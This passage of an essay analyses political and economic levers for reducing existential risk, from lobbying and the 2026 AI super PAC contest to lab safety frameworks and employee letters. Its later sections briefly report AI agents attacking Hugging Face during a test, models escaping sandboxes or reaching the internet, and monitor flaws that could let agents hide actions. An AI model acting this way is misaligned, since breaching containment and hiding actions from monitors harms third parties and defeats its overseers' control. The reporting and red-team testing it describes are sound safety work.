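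The organisation admits that the error is at least a factor of ten. It calls its inputs conservative but expects the figures to fall with further inquiry, which seems inconsistent. People who want to reduce existential risk tend to have unusual and specific aims, so they belong near the bottom of the range. The gain also depends on how the government would otherwise have spent the money. If a politician makes some spending three times as useful, only two-thirds of its new value is due to her.

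Even the top figure, £75 million, looks small by the standards used for existential risk. It was worth about $120 million in 2013. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assumed that their package of safety measures would lower risk by 0.025 basis points per billion dollars. At that rate, $120 million would lower risk by 0.003 basis points. A donor whose grants only just met Rethink Priorities' threshold could achieve the same reduction with $2 million.

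The argument for holding office therefore has to rest on laws, treaties and orders rather than budgets. The estimate leaves these powers out because they are harder to count. 80,000 Hours thinks they could, together with the chance to advocate ideas, make politics a clearly better career than finance for the right student. Its *Party politics* warns that the path is very competitive and seems to narrow later options more than many other paths do.

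### The civil service and advice

Officials and advisers can influence policy without winning elections. In 80,000 Hours' model, officials, regulators and international bodies together have a quarter of the influence over policy, twice as much as MPs and ministers, though they share it among far more people. Civil servants have some freedom in carrying out decisions, since even a narrowly defined budget item leaves many details open. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for one adviser's career, which would be difficult because most of an adviser's influence is informal and leaves little trace.

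The main weakness of advisers is that they have no authority over what happens next. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped to write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. It prompted the US government's first work on uranium. Six years later, Szilard and about seventy other scientists on the bomb project signed a petition to President Truman about using the bomb against Japan, but it never reached him. Szilard had more influence in starting the work than in restraining it, and the work created nuclear weapons, the oldest of the technological risks.

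### Lobbying

The largest study of whether lobbying works is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They wanted to avoid studying only famous fights, so they sampled registered federal lobbyists and asked what they had been working on. This produced 98 issues, most of them obscure. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue and their resources, and followed the issues for four years, from the end of Bill Clinton's presidency into George W. Bush's.

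On about 60% of the issues, policy didn't change. When it did, the change was usually substantial. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Baumgartner and his colleagues give several reasons why the status quo has an advantage. Congress has time for only a few issues, so defenders of existing policy often win because Congress never takes up the subject. Each side of an issue also tends to include both rich and poor groups, so the two sides' resources partly cancel out. And current policy already reflects earlier struggles, which the wealthy may have won. The study therefore shows that people who want change should expect to fail for years and that a bigger budget won't improve their odds much, but not that money is powerless.

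Lobbying can still be a good bet for someone worried about existential risk, since one rare but large change may repay many failures.

### Mass movements

The American nuclear freeze campaign appealed to voters to overcome the federal government's indifference. It began in 1980, when the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in every state referendum on it except Arizona's.

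Congress was harder to win over. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a non-binding one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate voted it down that October. A few weeks later, new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of 50 states.

The campaign failed to achieve its stated aim, but its indirect effects are disputed. Reagan opened talks on long-range missiles in 1982, softened his language about nuclear war, and in 1987 signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, which goes further than a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the treaty became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. The campaign probably made it politically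 harder for Reagan to ignore arms control and easier for Congress to limit new missiles, but it is much less likely that the treaty depended on it.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 tested whether money could buy power over AI policy. Two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) took opposite sides. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its biggest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

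Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*). Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

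The two groups' positions are closer than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes both as supporting some safeguards. They differ most on whether a federal law should override state laws, though Carson would accept an override if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

Estimates of the spending differ because they count different things. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a syndicated story on NDTV Profit. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts only spending for or against candidates that appears in federal records up to 6 November. Its total is $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want tighter control, including some outside Public First. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million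 across 68 seats. The groups' own totals probably include costs not recorded as spending on a particular candidate. The side that wanted more regulation spent more according to both the groups' own totals and *The AI Factions*.

### Alex Bores and Carrick Flynn

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and sought the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Sledge finds that the two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on his race. Stan reports that about $15 million was spent supporting him and $8.1 million opposing him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the support at $19 million because he includes other groups that favour regulation.

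Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because Rogelberg says Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The industry's side therefore spent $8 million opposing Bores, only for a candidate with similar views on AI to win. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who was more expert on AI than Lasher, but the two men would probably have voted the same way on most bills.

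The spending may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was signalling that it would punish people who regulate AI without the industry, while Public First was signalling that it would stand by them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of victory. Calvin isn't neutral, but Leading the Future did lose support from donors afterwards. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and that another major donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again.

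People worried about existential risk had tried something similar in 2022. Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had never held office, ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to help him, an unusually large sum for a House primary. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, so the super PAC had spent more than $700 for each vote he received. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%. Flynn's rivals made Bankman-Fried's money an issue, and voters who had never heard of Flynn learned about him and the money at the same time.

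Bores came much closer to winning than Flynn and, unlike him, had a record in office and a cause that voters had begun to hear about. Two losses are too few to show that such campaigns can't work, but they do show that outside money can draw attention to itself, a form of backlash that any group seeking power has to take into account. The damage from Flynn's campaign may even have carried over to Bores's. Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores linked his backers to Bankman-Fried, whom a jury had by then convicted of fraud. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls the claim inaccurate and says that Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruist movement.

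### South Carolina and Florida

In competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" after the huge computing facilities that many voters had come to resent. Stan says two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, and Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. Graham lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

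The result doesn't show that AI money hurt her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the money came in the final weeks, as her seat looked increasingly unsafe. The donors were responding to her weakness, so their spending would be correlated with defeat even if every advertisement won her some votes.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee donors the policies they want. The super PAC Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for the Republican Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. According to NDTV Profit, Donalds then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Super PACs can threaten to oppose officeholders at the next election, but they can't withdraw support they have already given.

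Generic advertising may make this more likely. Gold noted that Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas candidate never mentioned AI directly. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) calls the AI-funded advertisements generic and quotes one that praises an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Such messages can help a candidate win, but they give the winner no mandate on AI and leave voters without a promise to hold the winner to.

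### Why win rates mislead

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But a win rate measures a group's influence only if its candidates would otherwise have lost.

A group that backs 45 candidates who are certain to win and 3 who are certain to lose would have a 94% win rate without changing any result. If another group backed ten candidates in even contests and raised each one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it could expect a win rate of only 60%, but on average it would add one of its candidates to Congress.

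Leading the Future looks more like the group that backed candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the spring, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, Leading the Future was backing front-runners such as Julia Letlow in solidly Republican Louisiana. Gage lists three competitive general-election races that the network entered, all of which it lost.

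Primaries may be a fairer test, because few voters know the candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason, spending $27.38 million. In one Montana primary, Al Olszewski blamed his defeat on $877,000 of ads for his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, and nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been without the ads.

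Public First backed more candidates in competitive races, but its results mostly followed party lines. According to Gage, its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, while its Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so many of its winners might have won without help. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates between them, all of whom lost, but most were Republicans who might have lost anyway. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is stronger evidence that Guardrails Alliance, which helped to defeat him, had an effect, because a national swing towards his party can't explain his loss.

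Donors to candidates in safe seats may be seeking access rather than trying to affect the election. A member who never needed the money may still take the donor's call, and a few friendly members can be enough to stop a bill.

### Veto points and public opinion

A veto point is a stage in decision-making at which one actor can stop a measure. A US federal bill must pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The freeze resolution passed the House but failed in the Senate.

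Suppose, to simplify, that a bill must pass three stages and has an independent 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that chance to 49%, while opponents who block the bill at one stage reduce it to zero. Because supporters have to win at every stage, opponents can also choose the one where they have the most allies. This helps explain why Baumgartner's team saw so little change, and why a donor who only wants to prevent a law can benefit from a modest number of allies.

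The asymmetry helps whoever prefers the existing law, which is sometimes safety advocates rather than industry. Several states already regulate AI, and CNBC reports that Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to override those laws. Safety advocates benefited from the same veto points that make a strong federal law so hard to pass. A safety law that passed Congress would also be hard to repeal.

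People often answer worries about money and veto points by saying that politicians fear voters more than donors, and the 2026 results give this some support. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million, including $205 million on a Senate race in Texas that his candidate lost. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. The industry's super PAC had done well in 2024, and CNBC credits that campaign with helping to produce a law on digital currencies. Perhaps money has the most influence on subjects that few voters care about. If so, it will buy less influence over AI as public attention to the subject grows.

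Yet it is hard to say how much AI mattered to voters in 2026. Rogelberg cites research from earlier in the year that ranked it 29th of 39 issues. Gage reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and people may exaggerate the importance of any issue a pollster raises. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times says voters were also angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran.

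Local referendums are clearer evidence of opposition to data centres. By Gage's count, opponents won 40 of 41 votes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* replies that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. A voter who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction. Politicians who follow such voters might restrict construction without regulating the most dangerous AI systems.

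Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the election will decide AI policy, though he doubts that AI decided many votes. He expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He predicts that Congress will pass a bill early in 2027 requiring developers to test the most powerful models and get approval for them. President Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim thinks the Republican defeat may make Trump more willing to do so, but admits that Trump is unpredictable.

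## Economic influence: giving money, owning firms and working inside them

Until Congress passes the kind of law that Hashim predicts, AI companies will mostly decide for themselves what to build and how carefully to build it. People who hold no office can affect those decisions by giving money, founding their own companies or pressuring the owners of existing ones.

### Giving money away

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, defended earning to give in the early 2010s by asking who would otherwise have had the well-paid job. If a graduate turns down a post at a charity, the charity hires the next applicant, who may be nearly as good. If she joins a bank instead and gives away $100,000 a year, she takes the place of someone who would probably have kept the money. Almost all of the $100,000 is therefore additional, whereas someone else would have done much of her work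 at the charity.

The argument depends on the charity having a good second applicant and too little money. Once billionaires began to give to work on existential risk, the field became less short of money and more short of people. 80,000 Hours said in 2015 that only a small proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. If the couple give $50 million to a cause in one year, matching them would take 500 bankers giving $100,000 each.

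The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. Estimates for 2024 put philanthropic spending on AI safety at a little over $100 million, with about half or more coming from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also gave tens of millions of dollars a year to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Both totals have probably grown since. The two networks of AI super PACs say they spent about $117 million on the 2026 midterms alone.

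A funder that supplies half of a field's money also decides much of what the field studies. Applicants propose work they expect it to fund, and smaller donors often treat its grants as a mark of quality. If its staff misjudge a problem, few others have the budget to prove them wrong. Small donors can therefore be useful by funding what the big funder avoids. In 2024 Moskovitz's foundation withdrew from several minor fields, reportedly including research on whether digital minds could suffer, and the groups it dropped had to look for other donors.

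The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear work did more damage because MacArthur was such a large donor. It decided in 2021 to wind down its grants after an outside evaluation cast doubt on its main goal, which concerned the material used to make nuclear bombs. If MacArthur supplied 45% of the field's money, as Ord says, the remaining donors would have had to give 80% more to fill the gap, and they didn't. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. More experts might not have saved the treaty, given the poor relations between the American and Russian governments, but a government that wants to negotiate again will have fewer experts to call on.

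MacArthur gave its grantees notice and final grants, but Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund collapsed in days. Bankman-Fried was the most famous person who had ever earned to give, an idea MacAskill had suggested to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student. In February 2022 his fund announced that it would give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and by the autumn it had promised about $160 million. In November, customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, tried to withdraw their deposits, and FTX didn't have the money to pay them. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money they had been promised. Some had to return money they had already spent or set aside, because the people handling the bankruptcy wanted it for FTX's creditors. The charity that then housed 80,000 Hours agreed to pay back about $27 million.

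The next large donations may come from wealth made in AI. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's shares began trading in November 2026. These gifts could be far larger than everything described above. They could also leave many of the people who assess Anthropic dependent on its share price.

### Founding a company to make AI safer

FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and the sale of that stake later helped to repay its customers. It was an investment in a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Someone who thinks such systems could destroy humanity needs a good reason to build one. The usual argument has four premises:

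1. Somebody will build highly capable AI whether or not this company takes part.
2. A safety-minded company at the frontier changes what its rivals do, what researchers know or what the law requires.
3. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel those gains.
4. It keeps its commitments when they cost it money.

People have acted on this argument at least three times. Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and said the next year that he ranked AI as the top risk for the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Several senior staff later left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded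 Anthropic in 2021.

The belief that somebody will build AI anyway has been partly self-fulfilling. Each group distrusted whoever was ahead, which led to three frontier developers instead of one. The belief also conflates two claims, that AI will arrive eventually and that it will arrive soon. Even if AI will arrive eventually, a decision not to build it could delay its arrival by several years.

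In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if careful companies abstain from building AI, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian states get the technology. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American lead over China is large enough to make the threat from rivals a weak objection. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would oppose even that, his case for building AI rests on its benefits and his confidence that it can be safe, rather than on what rivals would do.

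### Whether rivals follow

The best-known practice that spread from one AI company to others is the safety framework, a published plan that names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have before it goes further. A framework might require much tighter security once a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first such framework. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Anthropic, more than 16 companies had committed to such plans by the Paris AI summit in early 2025.

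Anthropic provided an example, but it can't take all the credit. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea, and governments set the deadlines. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies made their promises at another intergovernmental summit in Seoul six months later.

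Companies can also copy a document more easily than good conduct. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and follows another in practice. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company like Meta or xAI, Musk's AI firm, couldn't easily game.

Amodei calls the hoped-for effect a "Race to the Top" and describes hiring as one way it works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has seen this firsthand, but he also has a strong motive to believe it. As thezvi points out, candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

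The events of autumn 2026 give a clearer test. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Later that month, a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies called for similar steps.

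The evaluators have since found things the public wouldn't otherwise know. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. These findings are good evidence that a frontier company can change what outsiders know.

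It is weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the change at OpenAI. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had to account for an embarrassing failure. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

### Whether it speeds up the race

Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company that leads the field has more power to pull others towards good practice, he writes, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that is behind. thezvi concludes that Anthropic could give up the lead and keep part of the benefit.

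A company's overall effect on risk depends heavily on how much it speeds up AI development. By a rough calculation from McAleese's guess about the value of a year of safety research, a company that brings highly capable AI forward by six months adds half a percentage point of risk. To reduce risk overall, it has to remove more than that by setting an example, publishing research or supporting laws. Nobody has a credible estimate of how much risk Anthropic adds or removes.

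The historical evidence is mixed. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. This restraint did little to prevent one. OpenAI, which was also founded on the safety argument, dramatically accelerated the race when it released ChatGPT that November, and Google and others hurried to catch up. Anthropic has since joined the leaders, which must have pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round of investment, has said that he welcomed a company focused on safety but also saw it as proliferation.

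Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. But delaying a model's release slows the race only if the company also waits to use the model itself. Anthropic could still have learned from Mythos during those months, and it may have used Mythos to help build its next model.

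### Whether it keeps its promises

All three companies have abandoned important commitments. DeepMind's founders reportedly made Google agree in 2014 not to let the military use their technology, but in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI promised in 2023 to use a fifth of its computing power over four years for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible less than a year later, and former staff said the team had never received its share.

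Anthropic's case matters most, because it had presented itself as the company that would keep its word. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace of development.

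That reasoning is hard to answer if one accepts that others will build AI anyway, but it weakens the whole argument, because the belief that justifies founding the company also justifies dropping any promise that would make it lose its place at the frontier. If the company drops its commitments whenever rivals are close, they protect people least when competition is most intense.

Companies did slow down later in 2026, however. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI also shelved the October release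 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports on the second training pause. During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has also patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood reported in its production safeguards, but those groups hadn't verified the fixes. The work was valuable, though OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to do it, since a company whose agents break into other firms' computers faces lawsuits and lost customers long before it threatens humanity.

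Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a company will slow down without an accident forcing it to. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says that no incident prompted the decision and that staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later ones more capable. This is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors.

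Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and says the pledge amounts to slowing to 85. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

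Outsiders can't easily check these promises. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. The post accepts that the delay happened because Anthropic had mentioned it in its prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

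These pauses are modest, as one would expect from companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies in these terms. A company can pause alone for 11 days with little harm to itself, but pausing for a year might put it out of business.

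OpenAI and Anthropic now say they want common rules to escape this trap. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

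The plans differ on who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for cheating. The proposal would set its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, but OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code that others can't check. A day after the proposal, Altman told an audience that AI progress would accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

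### Employees

Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can change jobs quickly, so they have unusual power over their employers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon found other contractors, and Google dropped its promise less than seven years later.

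Employees don't always use their power to make a company more cautious. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and the board reinstated him. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees who own part of a company have a reason to want it to grow, even if they joined to make AI safe.

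On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later, such as ways for countries to check on one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they didn't ask for a pause.

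Unlike the Maven petition, the letter had the support of company leaders. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that its signers included Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Employees and their bosses were asking the state to solve a problem that no company could solve alone, and the employees weren't threatening to leave or refuse work.

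Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests the signers may have had the politics at the time in mind. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few public rules. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Vague wording also makes it easier for people who disagree about the remedy to sign.

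The later debate used the letter's vocabulary. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing. Amodei took up the phrase eight days later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out a plan for domestic rules, on the grounds that they might have to come before an international agreement. By October Altman was presenting three proposals for pacing to his staff, though The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every developer to agree.

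It is difficult to say how much of this would have happened without the letter, because the Hugging Face attack became public in the same month. Amodei says two things convinced him to call for pacing, the attack and the recent acceleration of AI progress. The letter probably made it easier for executives to say publicly what the attack had made them think. As of early December, companies had not made any binding agreement to slow down.

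### Investors, insurers, customers and suppliers

Most investors want growth, and a company that sells shares to the public has more investors to please. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026. They had dipped below that price before the essay about delay came out, and they rose the morning it was published. Tech Trenches takes the rise as a sign that investors saw no real cost in a six-week delay, but concedes in the same post that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. Investors who care about safety can try to buy influence, but FTX's Anthropic shares had no voting rights, and a founder with many eager backers can choose the least demanding ones.

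Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents, since they pay for them. They can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they found the risk hard to price. Insurance works least well for the worst outcomes, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed billions of people, and after extinction nobody would be left to claim. The US government faced a milder version of this problem in 1957, when private insurers wouldn't fully cover a major nuclear accident, and Congress capped the industry's liability so that companies would build reactors. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep AI companies liable for the harm they cause, but think liability alone isn't enough.

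Customers and suppliers have the most leverage where a few of them dominate. An agency that funds biological research can require its grantees to order DNA only from firms that screen their customers, which rewards those firms for the expense of screening. In AI, Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Either company could in principle refuse to supply a reckless developer, but both have little commercial reason to turn away a large customer. The main pressure through chips has therefore come from governments, which use export controls to keep the best ones from China.

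### When the customer is the state

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows what can happen when a company restricts how a powerful customer uses its product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts it from Anthropic's court filing. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

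Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

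The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing something the military needed. Anthropic objects in its filing that this turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says the ruling may extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

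Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation upheld in September remained in force.

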